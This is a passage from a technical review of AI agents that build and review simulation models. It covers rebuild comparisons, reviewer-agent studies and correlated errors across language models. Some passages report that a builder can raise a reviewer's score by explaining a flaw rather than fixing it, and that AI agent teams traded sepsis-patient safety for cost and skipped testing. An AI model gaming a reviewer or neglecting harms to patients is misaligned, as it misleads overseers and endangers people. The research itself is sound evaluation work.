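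The workshop has 13 operators, a welding robot and overhead cranes that each serve one bay of the building. Each foundation needs 12 joints, and defective parts go back for rework. Experts, including one of the SimuLean study's two researchers, had modelled the workshop in the commercial program FlexSim. In the published model, each foundation took 4.84 working days, and the target was one foundation a week.

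The researchers wrote a specification of about 2,400 words from the original model. Opus then used it to build the workshop model nine times, six in SimuLean and three in SimPy.

| Model | Working days per foundation |
|---|---|
| Published model | 4.84 |
| Six SimuLean models | 4.86–5.12 |
| Three SimPy models | 5.11–5.14 |
| Published model, corrected | 4.98 ± 0.06 |
| Nine new models from the corrected specification | 4.96–5.00 |

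The SimuLean results were hard to interpret. They differed from each other by about 5%, and one was very close to the published figure. But the models that came closest to it were among those whose agents had reported simplifying some of the rules, so someone looking for confirmation could have chosen one of them and checked no further.

The SimPy models followed the specification literally and agreed closely with each other, but their simulated times were all about 6% longer than the published model's. An error in one SimPy model could not explain a difference they all shared, so the published model was examined stage by stage. It reserved the crane in the wrong bay while workers fitted certain parts together. Correcting this raised its result to 4.98 days.

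The correction matters for the investment decision. At 4.84 days, the workshop appears to meet its weekly target with about 3% to spare, but at around 5.0 days it met the target in only about half of the simulation runs.

Other checks had not detected the error. The busy hours of the welder, the robot and the cutting station matched the original data in every model, with or without the error, because they depend on the number of parts and the work each part needs, not on time spent waiting for a crane. The agents' own testing found two to five faults in each SimuLean model, such as a crane that stayed reserved at a full workplace, but it couldn't reveal that the specification contained a wrong rule.

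Some of the final agreement, within 0.4%, comes from the researchers revising the specification with the original model at hand. They had written the specification from that model, so the first nine models also contained the wrong crane rule, though it affected them differently. When the researchers corrected the rule, they also changed two rules for moving materials to match how the original model ran. They didn't adjust any numbers to fit a result. The discovery of the crane error doesn't depend on these revisions, because anyone can confirm it by inspecting the original model.

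### When rebuilding helps

If two models of the same system disagree, at least one is wrong or the request is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both builders may have made the same mistake. All nine models built for the doubled-demand task had the same error, so comparing any two of them would not have revealed it.

The operator error occurred in 15 of the 18 SimuLean attempts at that task. If two of those 18 models were picked at random, there is a 69% chance that both would have the error and a 29% chance that exactly one would. A SimPy version would have disagreed with the faulty models, since all three SimPy attempts at the task were correct. This is some evidence for rebuilding in a different tool, because a missing feature or awkward default in one tool is then less likely to lead both builders into the same error.

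The second builder can also be a person. Monks and colleagues wrote a call-centre model by hand in SimPy and compared it with the version their system had generated from a drawing for another simulator. None of the six measures, which covered waiting times, queues and staff utilisation, differed significantly. That is weaker evidence than passing an equivalence test, but they ran each model 115 times, so a large error would probably have shown up.

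AI agents have made rebuilding much cheaper. A SimPy version of the welding workshop, including an experiment and a search for a better design, took about 14 minutes and cost about $2. The SimuLean versions took about 100 minutes and $39 on the first specification, but gave the engineers a 3D model they could watch and question. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira estimate from experience that a simulation engineer would need about two weeks to build and debug such a model.

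For the hospital model, a second agent could write the program from the five equations without seeing the first one. If only the first program mixes up the average stay and the discharge rate, the two programs' peaks will differ widely and the team will look for the cause. But if both agents receive the same wrong figure for the average stay, their results will agree, and the team can catch the error only by checking the hospital's records.

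Rebuilding also requires a description complete enough to build from. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira cite an earlier project that used generative AI to rebuild two published healthcare models, with an expert guiding the AI through 22 rounds for one and 31 for the other. The project reproduced the published results for only one model. *A Dual-LLM Supervised Workflow for Replicating Agent-based Models* (2026) points out that few agent-based models are ever tested by rebuilding them.

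Published descriptions are especially incomplete for simulations in which language models play the people. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) reviewed 28 of these simulations in *ODD+LLM* and found that the papers left 77% of the details about building prompts and reading the answers undetermined. The missing details don't always matter. When the researchers rebuilt one simulation and varied six choices its paper had left open, every reasonable reading gave about the same result, but nobody could have known that without trying the alternatives. If a rebuilt model disagrees with a paper this incomplete, the cause may be an error in either model or a different guess about what the paper left out.

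## Adding AI agents as reviewers

Rebuilding a model gives the team a second result to compare with the first. It takes less work to add a reviewer agent, which inspects the first model and can send it back to the agent that built it. Several recent systems for building simulation models include such an agent, but few studies have measured whether it improves the models.

### How a review loop works

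Suppose a builder agent receives the five equations of the hospital model and writes a program. Ordinary software first checks that the program runs. If it does, the reviewer agent gets the program and a checklist, which might include checking that every term in the equations appears in the code, that every parameter has the right unit, and that the five stocks add up to the town's population.

The reviewer returns a verdict and a reason for each item. If the builder has entered the average stay instead of the discharge rate, a useful reason would include the faulty entry and the correct value, 0.1 per day. The builder repairs the program, and the reviewer rechecks the whole list, because a repair can break something that was right before.

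The loop ends when every item passes or when the agents reach a fixed number of rounds. Without a limit, the agents could continue indefinitely, for example if the reviewer keeps objecting to a correct line. If they reach the limit, a person should look at the model before delivery, because some items still haven't passed.

### What the reviewer sees and what it can do

A reviewer can find only errors that show up in the material it receives. *SimuGen* (Ren, Zang and Guo, 2025) describes a system that rebuilds a model in Simulink, a widely used simulation program, from a picture of its block diagram. One agent lists the blocks and connections in the picture. The reviewer gets this list and a description of each block type, but not the picture. It can notice that two signals feed the same input, but it can't tell whether a permissible connection matches the picture.

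In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (Wilke, 2026), the reviewer gets the original evidence instead. The agents calculate the strength of a steel bracket from a photograph, and the reviewer counts the bracket's features in the photograph itself rather than checking the builder's count. For the hospital model, this would mean giving the reviewer the authority's original request as well as the builder's summary of it.

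A reviewer that can run a model can measure what it does instead of working it out from the code. But running the model doesn't require a second agent. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) presents a system in which the agent that builds a model also tests each step on a temporary copy. The agent first checks that the commands run, then checks the result by reading back properties such as the number of mesh elements and looking at an image of the model to see, for example, whether a load points the right way. A step becomes part of the model only if it passes both checks. The system passed 16 of 18 runs on six engineering benchmark problems. Before crediting an improvement to a separate reviewer, a study therefore has to rule out that the builder could have achieved the same by running its own tests.

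The designers also have to decide whether the reviewer can block a model or only comment on it. Wilke's reviewers can reject the work and send it back, pass it, or pass it conditionally, with a warning that an engineer must resolve before signing the report. The conditional pass is useful for marginal results, such as a stress that still changes slightly when the mesh gets finer.

People can enter the process at several points. Wilke's system brings in a person after five failed rounds, and an engineer always has to sign off the result. In MarkovSim, an engineer approves the plan before the agent builds anything, and the agent asks for help when it is uncertain or has failed a fixed number of times. In the tests, another agent played the engineer. Early approval can stop a wrong assumption before the agent builds on it, and the final sign-off is the last chance to catch anything the agents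 missed.

### A Creator and an Inspector

*LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, May 2026) contains the most detailed measurement of a reviewer agent so far. A constitutive model describes how a material responds to being stretched, squeezed or sheared. In this study, it is a small neural network that calculates the energy stored in the deformed material, which is then used to calculate the stress.

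An agent called the Creator writes the network as a Python program. Software checks that the program runs, can learn from the data and can be saved. A second agent, the Inspector, then reads the code and judges it against nine physical constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Thermodynamic consistency | Deforming the material and returning it to its starting shape creates no energy |
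| Stress symmetry | Internal stresses don't make a small piece of material spin |
| Objectivity | Rotating the deformed sample as a whole doesn't change its energy |
| Material symmetry | Turning the sample before loading makes no difference if the material is the same in both directions |
| Polyconvexity | The energy function has a shape that keeps the material stable |
| Growth condition | Squeezing the material to nothing would take infinite energy |
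| Energy normalisation | The undeformed sample stores no energy |
| Stress normalisation | The undeformed sample has no stress |
| Non-negative energy | No deformation gives a stored energy below zero |

If the Inspector finds a violation, it returns the model to the Creator with the reasons. After the first approval, the Creator has two more rounds to improve the fit to the data, and the Inspector reviews each new version. Every run yields three approved models, and the system selects the most accurate.

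To find out which models were actually valid, the researchers wrote a numerical test for each constraint except the growth condition, which needed none because the study treats all its materials as incompressible. The test for thermodynamic consistency, for example, deforms the simulated material along a closed path in small steps and adds up the work. The net work must be zero to within 1% of the total work done along the path. The tests try many deformations but not all, so the true share of valid models may be slightly lower than the figures below.

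The researchers ran each version of the system ten times on each of four datasets, covering brain tissue, pig skin and two kinds of rubber. Each version produced 120 approved models. They used two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and the open model Kimi K2.5. In a further version, the Inspector could call the numerical tests as tools but was instructed to do so only when uncertain.

| Version | Valid models, Opus | Valid models, Kimi | Extra tokens, Opus / Kimi |
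|---|---|---|---|
| Creator alone | 90% | 47% | – |
| With Inspector | 95% | 60% | 58% / 52% |
| With Inspector and tests | 93% | 83% | 79% / 229% |

The gain for Opus could be due to chance. If the 120 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would be about −2 to +12 percentage points for Opus and about 0 to +26 for Kimi. The real uncertainty is greater because the three models from each run are revisions of each other. Kimi's jump to 83% with the tests is much too large to be due to chance.

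### Were the Inspector's verdicts right?

Tacke and colleagues also examined a random sample of the models the Inspector had rejected. Of those rejected by the Opus Inspector working without tools, 97% were valid. The researchers consider this caution desirable because it is safer to question a valid model than to accept an invalid one.

But 95% of the models that the Opus Inspector accepted were also valid, so its verdicts barely distinguished valid models from invalid ones. If the improvement from 90% to 95% is real, it must have another cause. For example, the Creator may have written more careful code in response to the comments, even if the comments were mistaken.

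Kimi's verdicts were more informative. Without tools, 63% of the models it rejected were invalid, compared with 40% of those it accepted. With tools, these figures were 80% and 17%. Kimi usually called either all the tests or none. Opus called one or two, and in a few cases it missed a violation because it didn't test the relevant constraint. Most of these violations concerned material symmetry.

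The study also reports that the Creator resolved 90% of objections at the first attempt for Opus and 72% for Kimi. However, the Inspector judges whether an objection has been resolved when it gives its next verdict. Most of the objections the Opus Inspector raised without tools were mistaken, so the 90% mainly shows that the Inspector rarely repeated them.

Tacke and colleagues let the Inspector decide how to use the tests because they wanted to measure what the language models could do on their own. A team that has such tests should run all of them on every simulation model, because this would catch every model counted as invalid in the study. Reviewer agents are more useful for requirements that nobody has managed to turn into a test, such as whether the simulation model answers the client's question.

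### How a reviewer can make models worse

In the main experiment, the instructions explained what each constraint required, and the Inspector's instructions also included hints on how to satisfy it. Tacke and colleagues repeated the experiment on one rubber dataset with instructions that only named the constraints. The Opus Creator alone still produced valid models 83% of the time. When the Inspector was added, none of the 30 approved models was valid.

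The Inspector objected to properties the models already had, such as the growth condition. In almost every round, the Creator responded by adding a term that depends on the change in the material's volume. This term broke material symmetry, and the Inspector approved the result. When the Inspector could run the numerical tests, 90% of the models were valid.

The fault may have been harmless. The test for material symmetry includes both rotations and mirror images, and a term that depends only on volume can fail only the mirror-image part, because rotations don't change the volume. No real load turns a piece of rubber into its mirror image. Tacke and colleagues attribute the collapse to how Opus behaves with poor instructions, and point out that the Inspector helped Kimi under the same conditions, raising its share of valid models from 0% to 30%. Still, the case shows that a reviewer's mistaken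 objection can lead the builder to damage a correct model.

Whether review helps therefore also depends on what happens after a rejection. As in the earlier formula for a pass, p is the share of invalid models before review, and d and f are the shares of invalid and valid models that the reviewer rejects. Let r be the share of rejected invalid models that the builder repairs, and b the share of wrongly rejected models that it breaks. After one round of review, the share of invalid models is:

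p − p·d·r + (1 − p)·f·b

Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of invalid models and wrongly rejects 20% of valid ones. The builder then repairs 80% of the invalid models that were caught and breaks 10% of the valid models that were rejected. If 13% of the models are invalid at first, as in the factory study, review reduces the share to 8.5%, but if only 3% are invalid, review raises it to 3.5%. At these assumed rates, review increases the share of invalid models whenever fewer than about 4% are invalid at first.

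A better builder therefore needs a more accurate reviewer. One way to limit the damage from mistaken objections is to change the model only when the reviewer can produce a run that shows the fault.

### Better syntax, mixed results on meaning

*Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a longer chain of agents called RADIANT. The agents start with a list of requirements for an underwater vehicle. They extract the main concepts, define a small modelling language for the vehicle, write a program that builds a system model in that language, and design a state machine that specifies which modes the safety controller has and when it switches between them. At each stage, one agent generates the output, another checks it and a repair agent corrects errors, up to a limited number of attempts.

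The researchers compared the chain with a single agent that got one attempt per stage, using three language models and ten runs of each version. The table shows the change from the single agent to the chain. The last three rows are F1 scores, which measure agreement with an expert's solution and fall if elements are missing or extra.

| Measure | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3-max | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
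| Modelling language has valid syntax | 50% → 100% | 0% → 80% | 100% → 100% |
| Program builds a usable system model | 0 → 10 of 10 | 0 → 4 of 10 | 0 → 0 of 10 |
| Concepts | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.80 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
| Classes in the language | 0.93 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.92 → 0.86 |
| State machine | 0.97 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.97 |

The chain improved syntax wherever there was room for improvement, but improved content only for DeepSeek. Sonnet's chain tended to add too much, which lowered its score for classes. After a strict correction for the study's 15 comparisons, three gains and two losses remain significant. The losses are in Qwen's state machines, which were slightly worse, and Sonnet's classes. The single agent had already done well on both.

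Even the gains in syntax may not come from the second agent. All ten of Qwen's single-agent runs left out the same required line at the start of the file. An ordinary parser detects this error, and a single agent might have corrected it if given the parser's message and a second attempt.

The SimuGen results show how much the benefit of a reviewer depends on the other checks. SimuGen also has a debugging agent, which traces faults using error messages from running the model. Ren and colleagues removed each agent in turn and tested the system on nine small models, the largest with 14 blocks. They scored each test by averaging the share of blocks and the share of connections reproduced, so extra connections do not lower the score.

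| | With reviewer | Without reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| With debugging agent | 94.5% | 89.6% |
| Without debugging agent | 83.9% | 51.7% |

(The paper gives 86.2% where the table has 89.6%, but 89.6% is the average of its nine individual scores.)

The reviewer added 32 points when the system had one attempt at running the model, but only 5 when the debugging agent could trace errors and have them repaired. Running the model would therefore have revealed much of what the reviewer caught. Three quarters of the 5-point gain comes from one task, a transistor circuit. Ren and colleagues also report that most run-time errors came from faulty connections the reviewer had missed.

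A master's thesis from Aalto University, *Multi-agent generative modeling of electro-mechanical system components*, reports much weaker results. An "architect" agent turned the user's request into a formal problem, an "engineer" wrote the code and a "scientist" reviewed its scientific logic. The first-pass score was 11% and the overall accuracy was 26%. The engineer's code was consistently correct as code, but the scientist missed several scientific errors in it. Most failures started with the architect, which struggled to work out what the user needed.

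### Scoring a model from its plots

A reviewer can also judge a simulation model by its output alone. *LLM-Assisted Credibility Scoring for Simulation Models from Raw Time-Series via Automatic Visualization* (Shrikant, Andelfinger and Cai, 2026) presents AutoCred, a system that does this. The language model ChatGPT-5.1 reads a description of the simulation and lists the behaviours it should show, with a weight for each. It then writes a program to plot the data, describes what the plots show and scores each behaviour from 0 to 1. A further step checks for contradictions, such as equal weights for behaviours that the description ranks by importance. The credibility score is the weighted average of the behaviour scores over all runs.

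The researchers tested AutoCred seven times on each version of three simulations.

| Simulation | Version | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves and sheep | Realistic settings | 94–95% |
| | Wolves gain little from food and die out | 9–11% |
| Flocking birds | Realistic settings | 94–96% |
| | Four distorted settings | 10–31% |
| Financial returns | Standard model | 96–98% |
| | Volatility held constant | 21–22% |
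| | A required effect is missing | 84–87% |
| | The same, but the description reveals that the model is symmetric | 91–93% |

The scores are stable and clearly separate the extreme cases. In another test, AutoCred judged 50 snapshots of simulated swarms, and its estimates agreed with people's labels much better than random guesses would.

However, most of these versions are not faulty models. In the wolf-and-sheep simulation, the researchers changed only the settings, and a correct program should show the wolves dying out under the new ones. The run scored low because it didn't show the coexistence that the description asked for, so the score can't be used to judge whether the program has errors. Only the version with constant volatility removes a mechanism, and the effect is obvious in a plot.

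The missing effect in the financial model is a harder test. Share prices tend to fluctuate more after a fall than after an equally large rise, a pattern called the leverage effect. The standard model treats rises and falls alike, so it can't produce this effect. When the researchers made the effect a requirement, the score dropped by only about 11 points and stayed above 80%, so a team using 80% as its threshold would have accepted the model.

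Averaging makes such results likely. If a behaviour carries 15% of the weight, a model that fails it completely and scores 95% on everything else still gets 81%. NASA's warning against combining grades applies here too. A requirement that the decision depends on should have its own pass mark.

The last row of the table is more worrying, because the score rose once the description included the fact that the model was symmetric, although the required leverage effect was still missing. Shrikant and colleagues regard the higher score as correct, because the requirement contradicted the description. But someone who needs the leverage effect would want the model rejected in both cases. The result suggests that a builder can improve a reviewer's verdict by explaining a shortcoming instead of fixing it, so it may be better to withhold the builder's explanations until the reviewer has given a first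 verdict.

Plots also hide errors of scale. The faulty hospital program peaks at 9 patients and the correct one at 700, but both produce a smooth rise and fall. A reviewer that looks for a typical epidemic curve would pass both unless the description includes a rough figure to compare with. Shrikant and colleagues suggest that experts check AutoCred's list of behaviours and weights, and they don't claim that it can replace experts.

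### Demonstrations without a comparison

Other systems include reviewers, but their developers haven't measured what the reviewers contribute. *Automated Generation of Simulation Models for Production and Logistics Processes* (Krämer and Heger, 2026) describes five agents that turn a conversation with a user into a factory model. One asks about the requirements, one plans the model and one writes the code. A validator checks the code, a tester compares the model with the user's goals, and either can send the model back.

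The researchers tried this on one small factory with two machines and two transport vehicles. The agents' simulation model made 21 products in eight hours, compared with 23 for a model from the researchers' earlier system, which used one language model and manual corrections.

A hand calculation supports both figures. The second machine needs 20 minutes per product, and the first product is finished after about 33 minutes. If the next part is always waiting at the machine, another product follows every 20 minutes, for a total of 23 products. If a vehicle fetches the part only when the machine is free, each product takes at least 21.5 minutes, for a total of 21. The factory was supposed to work the second way, so the new model is better.

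The reviewers may not have contributed to the improvement. Krämer and Heger attribute it to the first agent's precise questions about how the vehicles work, and the new system also used different language models. They did not run the system without the validator and tester, or count the faults these agents found or the correct code they rejected. The study shows that such a chain of agents can produce a correct model for about 20 cents, but not whether it would have done so without the reviewers.

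Wilke's bracket example shows how an engineer can trace and question the agents' decisions, but it is also only one case, so it can't show how often the reviewers are right.

### Designing a fair test of review

The table compares the studies by what they measured.

| Study | Same task without review | Equal computing effort | Planted faults | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacke and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes, in a sample |
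| Wei and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ren and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shrikant and colleagues | No | No | Changed settings and one removed mechanism | Only three valid models |
| Krämer and Heger | No | No | No | No |

None of these studies compares review with another use of the same computing effort. The Opus Inspector increased token use by 58%, and the Creator could have used those tokens to reread its own code or write more tests. If it had also reached 95% that way, the benefit would have come from the extra work and not from a second agent.

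A fair test could begin by having a builder agent produce a few hundred models and saving every one before any review. The researchers would then put a copy of each model through four treatments:

- They leave the model as it is.
- Ordinary software tests it, and the builder gets the error messages.
- The builder reviews its own model, with as many tokens as the reviewer would use.
- A separate agent reviews it, and the builder makes repairs.

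Since every treatment starts with the same models, chance differences in what the builder produces can't distort the comparison. The researchers should judge the final models with a reference model or hidden tests that none of the agents can use. They should also report how many wrong models became right and how many right ones became wrong, because the net change alone doesn't show how much damage a reviewer did.

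The builder's own mistakes may be too few or too similar to show what the reviewer can detect, so the test also needs planted faults. For the hospital model, these could include a length of stay entered as a rate, a death rate applied to the wrong stock and a rule missing from the request. Some of the faults should leave the output looking plausible, like many of the silent errors in the factory study.

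The reviewer must also receive untouched models, without being told which they are. If every model had a fault, a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The proportion of faulty models also matters, because a reviewer that expects faults in half the models may reject too many when only one in ten is faulty.

Such a test has to be fairly large. A study with separate groups needs about 430 models per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in invalid models from 10% to 5%. If the same models are used in every treatment, about 220 are enough, assuming that review corrects 6% of them and makes 1% invalid. An agent typically needed about two minutes to build a factory model, so building 220 would take about seven hours. Writing reference models and realistic faults would take much longer.

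## Errors that several reviewers share

A team may add a second reviewer agent when the first misses too many faults. How much the second one helps depends on how many of those faults it catches.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share q of the faults. If their misses are independent, both miss q × q of them. If not, the correlation ρ between their misses measures the overlap. It is 0 for independent misses and 1 if the two always miss the same faults. The share that both miss is:

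q² + ρq(1 − q)

If each reviewer misses half of the faults (q = 0.5), two independent reviewers both miss 25% of them. If the correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.6, they both miss 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 40%. The first reviewer misses 50%, so the second catches only a fifth of those, although it catches half of all faults on its own. In general, the second reviewer catches a share (1 − q)(1 − ρ) of the faults the first one missed.

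Assuming that reviewers make errors independently is most misleading when the reviewers are good. If two reviewers each miss 10% of the faults, they would both miss 1% of them if their errors were independent, but 6.4% if their errors had a correlation of ρ = 0.6.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the formula for how often two reviewers with different miss rates both miss a fault, and points out that this can't exceed the better reviewer's own miss rate. A more accurate second reviewer can therefore help more than one whose misses are less correlated with the first's. Suppose the first reviewer misses half the faults. If the second also misses half, and the correlation between their misses is only 0.3, together they leave 32.5% of faults undetected. If the second misses only 20%, they leave at most 20% undetected, even if the first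 misses all of those too.

A team can measure how often reviewers miss the same errors by planting faults in the model. If two reviewers each miss 30 of 100 planted faults, and 20 of those are missed by both, their errors overlap more than chance would explain. If their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss only 9 of the same faults. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is (0.20 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.5.

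### More reviewers, more false alarms

Each added reviewer can also reject valid models. If five independent reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of valid models and one flag is enough to reject a model, they reject 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of valid models. In a batch like the one in the factory study, where 13% of models were invalid, about three quarters of the rejections would be mistaken.

The team can require more than one rejection. The table assumes that each reviewer catches half of the faulty models and flags 10% of the valid ones. In the "shared" columns, all five reviewers give the same verdict on 60% of the models, as if they were one reviewer, and judge the rest independently. The correlation is then 0.6.

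| Rule for rejecting a model | Faulty caught, independent | Valid rejected, independent | Faulty caught, shared | Valid rejected, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer only | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Any of five | 97% | 41% | 69% | 22% |
| At least two of five | 81% | 8% | 63% | 9% |
| At least three of five | 50% | 1% | 50% | 6% |

Requiring two rejections works very well if reviewers err independently, but when they share errors it catches 63%, compared with 50% for a single reviewer, and takes five times the work.

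### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known evidence on shared errors comes from human programmers. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Its reliability depends on the assumption that the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a large test of that assumption.

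Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a hypothetical anti-missile system. The program reads radar data, evaluates 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

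Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. That happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed together.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which they had improved after an earlier experiment. One university's teaching doesn't explain the shared faults either, because all those they analysed involved programs from both universities.

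Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the student programmers' working methods were too casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small. They also pointed to their own later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which they found very few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that identical faults are the wrong thing to count because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the UCLA group had not reported how often failures coincided, and that their own programs failed less often than those in earlier UCLA experiments with published failure rates. Their strongest point is that a NASA-led experiment, with 20 programs developed at four universities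 by a method close to UCLA's, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

They accepted that their result came from one small problem and might not extend to others. They had claimed only that calculations based on independence could overstate reliability, not that voting was useless. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify the independence assumption for systems that must almost never fail.

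### The same experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the anti-missile specification to AI coding agents. Combinations of five agent tools, 23 language models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

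Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. They had to test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For a flat triangle, the first circle is much larger than the second. If two points are 2 units apart and the third is 0.1 units from the midpoint between them, a circle of radius 1 contains all three, but the circle through them has a radius of about 5. The mistake occurred in all three programming languages and in programs from several agent tools. Other shared failures came from the specification's ambiguous definition of an angle.

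Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. More than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which two better ones can outvote. But the worst groups failed 419 times, because two of their three programs failed on the same inputs.

In a larger study with more varied tasks, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved only 43–44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24–27% if all the programs came from one language model. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for unconventional solutions. Failures overlapped more on edge cases such as the largest permitted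 input, where a second opinion would be most useful.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Studies of language models answering questions or judging answers also find shared errors, but disagree about what causes them.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. Having the same developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points there and by about 7 on another leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers.

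Newer models can share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. The formula above gives a similar figure, about 7.4, for an error rate of 8%. Across six leading models, the correlation was 0.42 between developers and 0.40 between models from the same developer, so choosing a model from another developer did not make errors less correlated. The correlation between these models and smaller open ones was only 0.07.

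However, more capable models don't always share more errors. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models' failures differed more from those of other models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, although several other models had very similar error patterns.

In a larger panel, even moderate correlation between judges' errors cancels most of the benefit of extra members. If the average correlation is ρ, k judges are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and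 adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

Correlations between pairs of reviewers can understate how often a whole panel fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 language models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. A statistical model based on the overlap between pairs predicted about half as many.

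Some published error correlations make models look less independent than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three language models. Each error is the forecast minus the actual outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so even good forecasters working separately would have correlated errors.

None of these studies had language models review simulation models, so their correlations don't directly apply to such reviews. The nearest case is the doubled-demand task in the factory study, where all nine attempts misread the request the same way.

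### Diffusion of responsibility

Agents in a team may also miss a fault because each leaves it to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of AI agents served business goals better than single agents but were less aligned. A later study, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), investigated why.

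In the main task, agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible with the given data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

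With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 1 and 5 points with two less capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other models.

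The researchers then had another language model read the agents' transcripts. Teams using Mythos Preview were less likely to have an agent that tested the complete program on real data or noticed that patients would be harmed, and agents that noticed were less likely to try to fix the problem. The table gives the average improvement over the ordinary team on the sepsis task, and how much of it these three behaviours explain statistically.

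| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, percentage points | Explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | +13 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | +15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | +32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the coders, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and was allowed to change any part of it. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible did not reliably work. Review by dedicated reviewers, the other coders or the manager did not reliably work either, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system.

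The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. On its own, the document helped modestly and inconsistently. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but Srinivasan and colleagues think it made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable arrangement in both tasks, though with Opus 4.6 it only narrowed the gap on the recommender.

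The explanation is less certain than the gap itself. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. For the recommender, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap. Because the two goals conflicted, the scores reflect which goal the agents favoured, not how good they were at finding faults.

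Still, the same thing could easily happen in a review of the hospital model. If one agent checks the infection equations and another checks the hospital equations, it might be that neither runs the whole model and notices the implausible peak of 9 patients. The team should make one agent responsible for running the whole model and following up any implausible results.

### Ways to make reviewers differ

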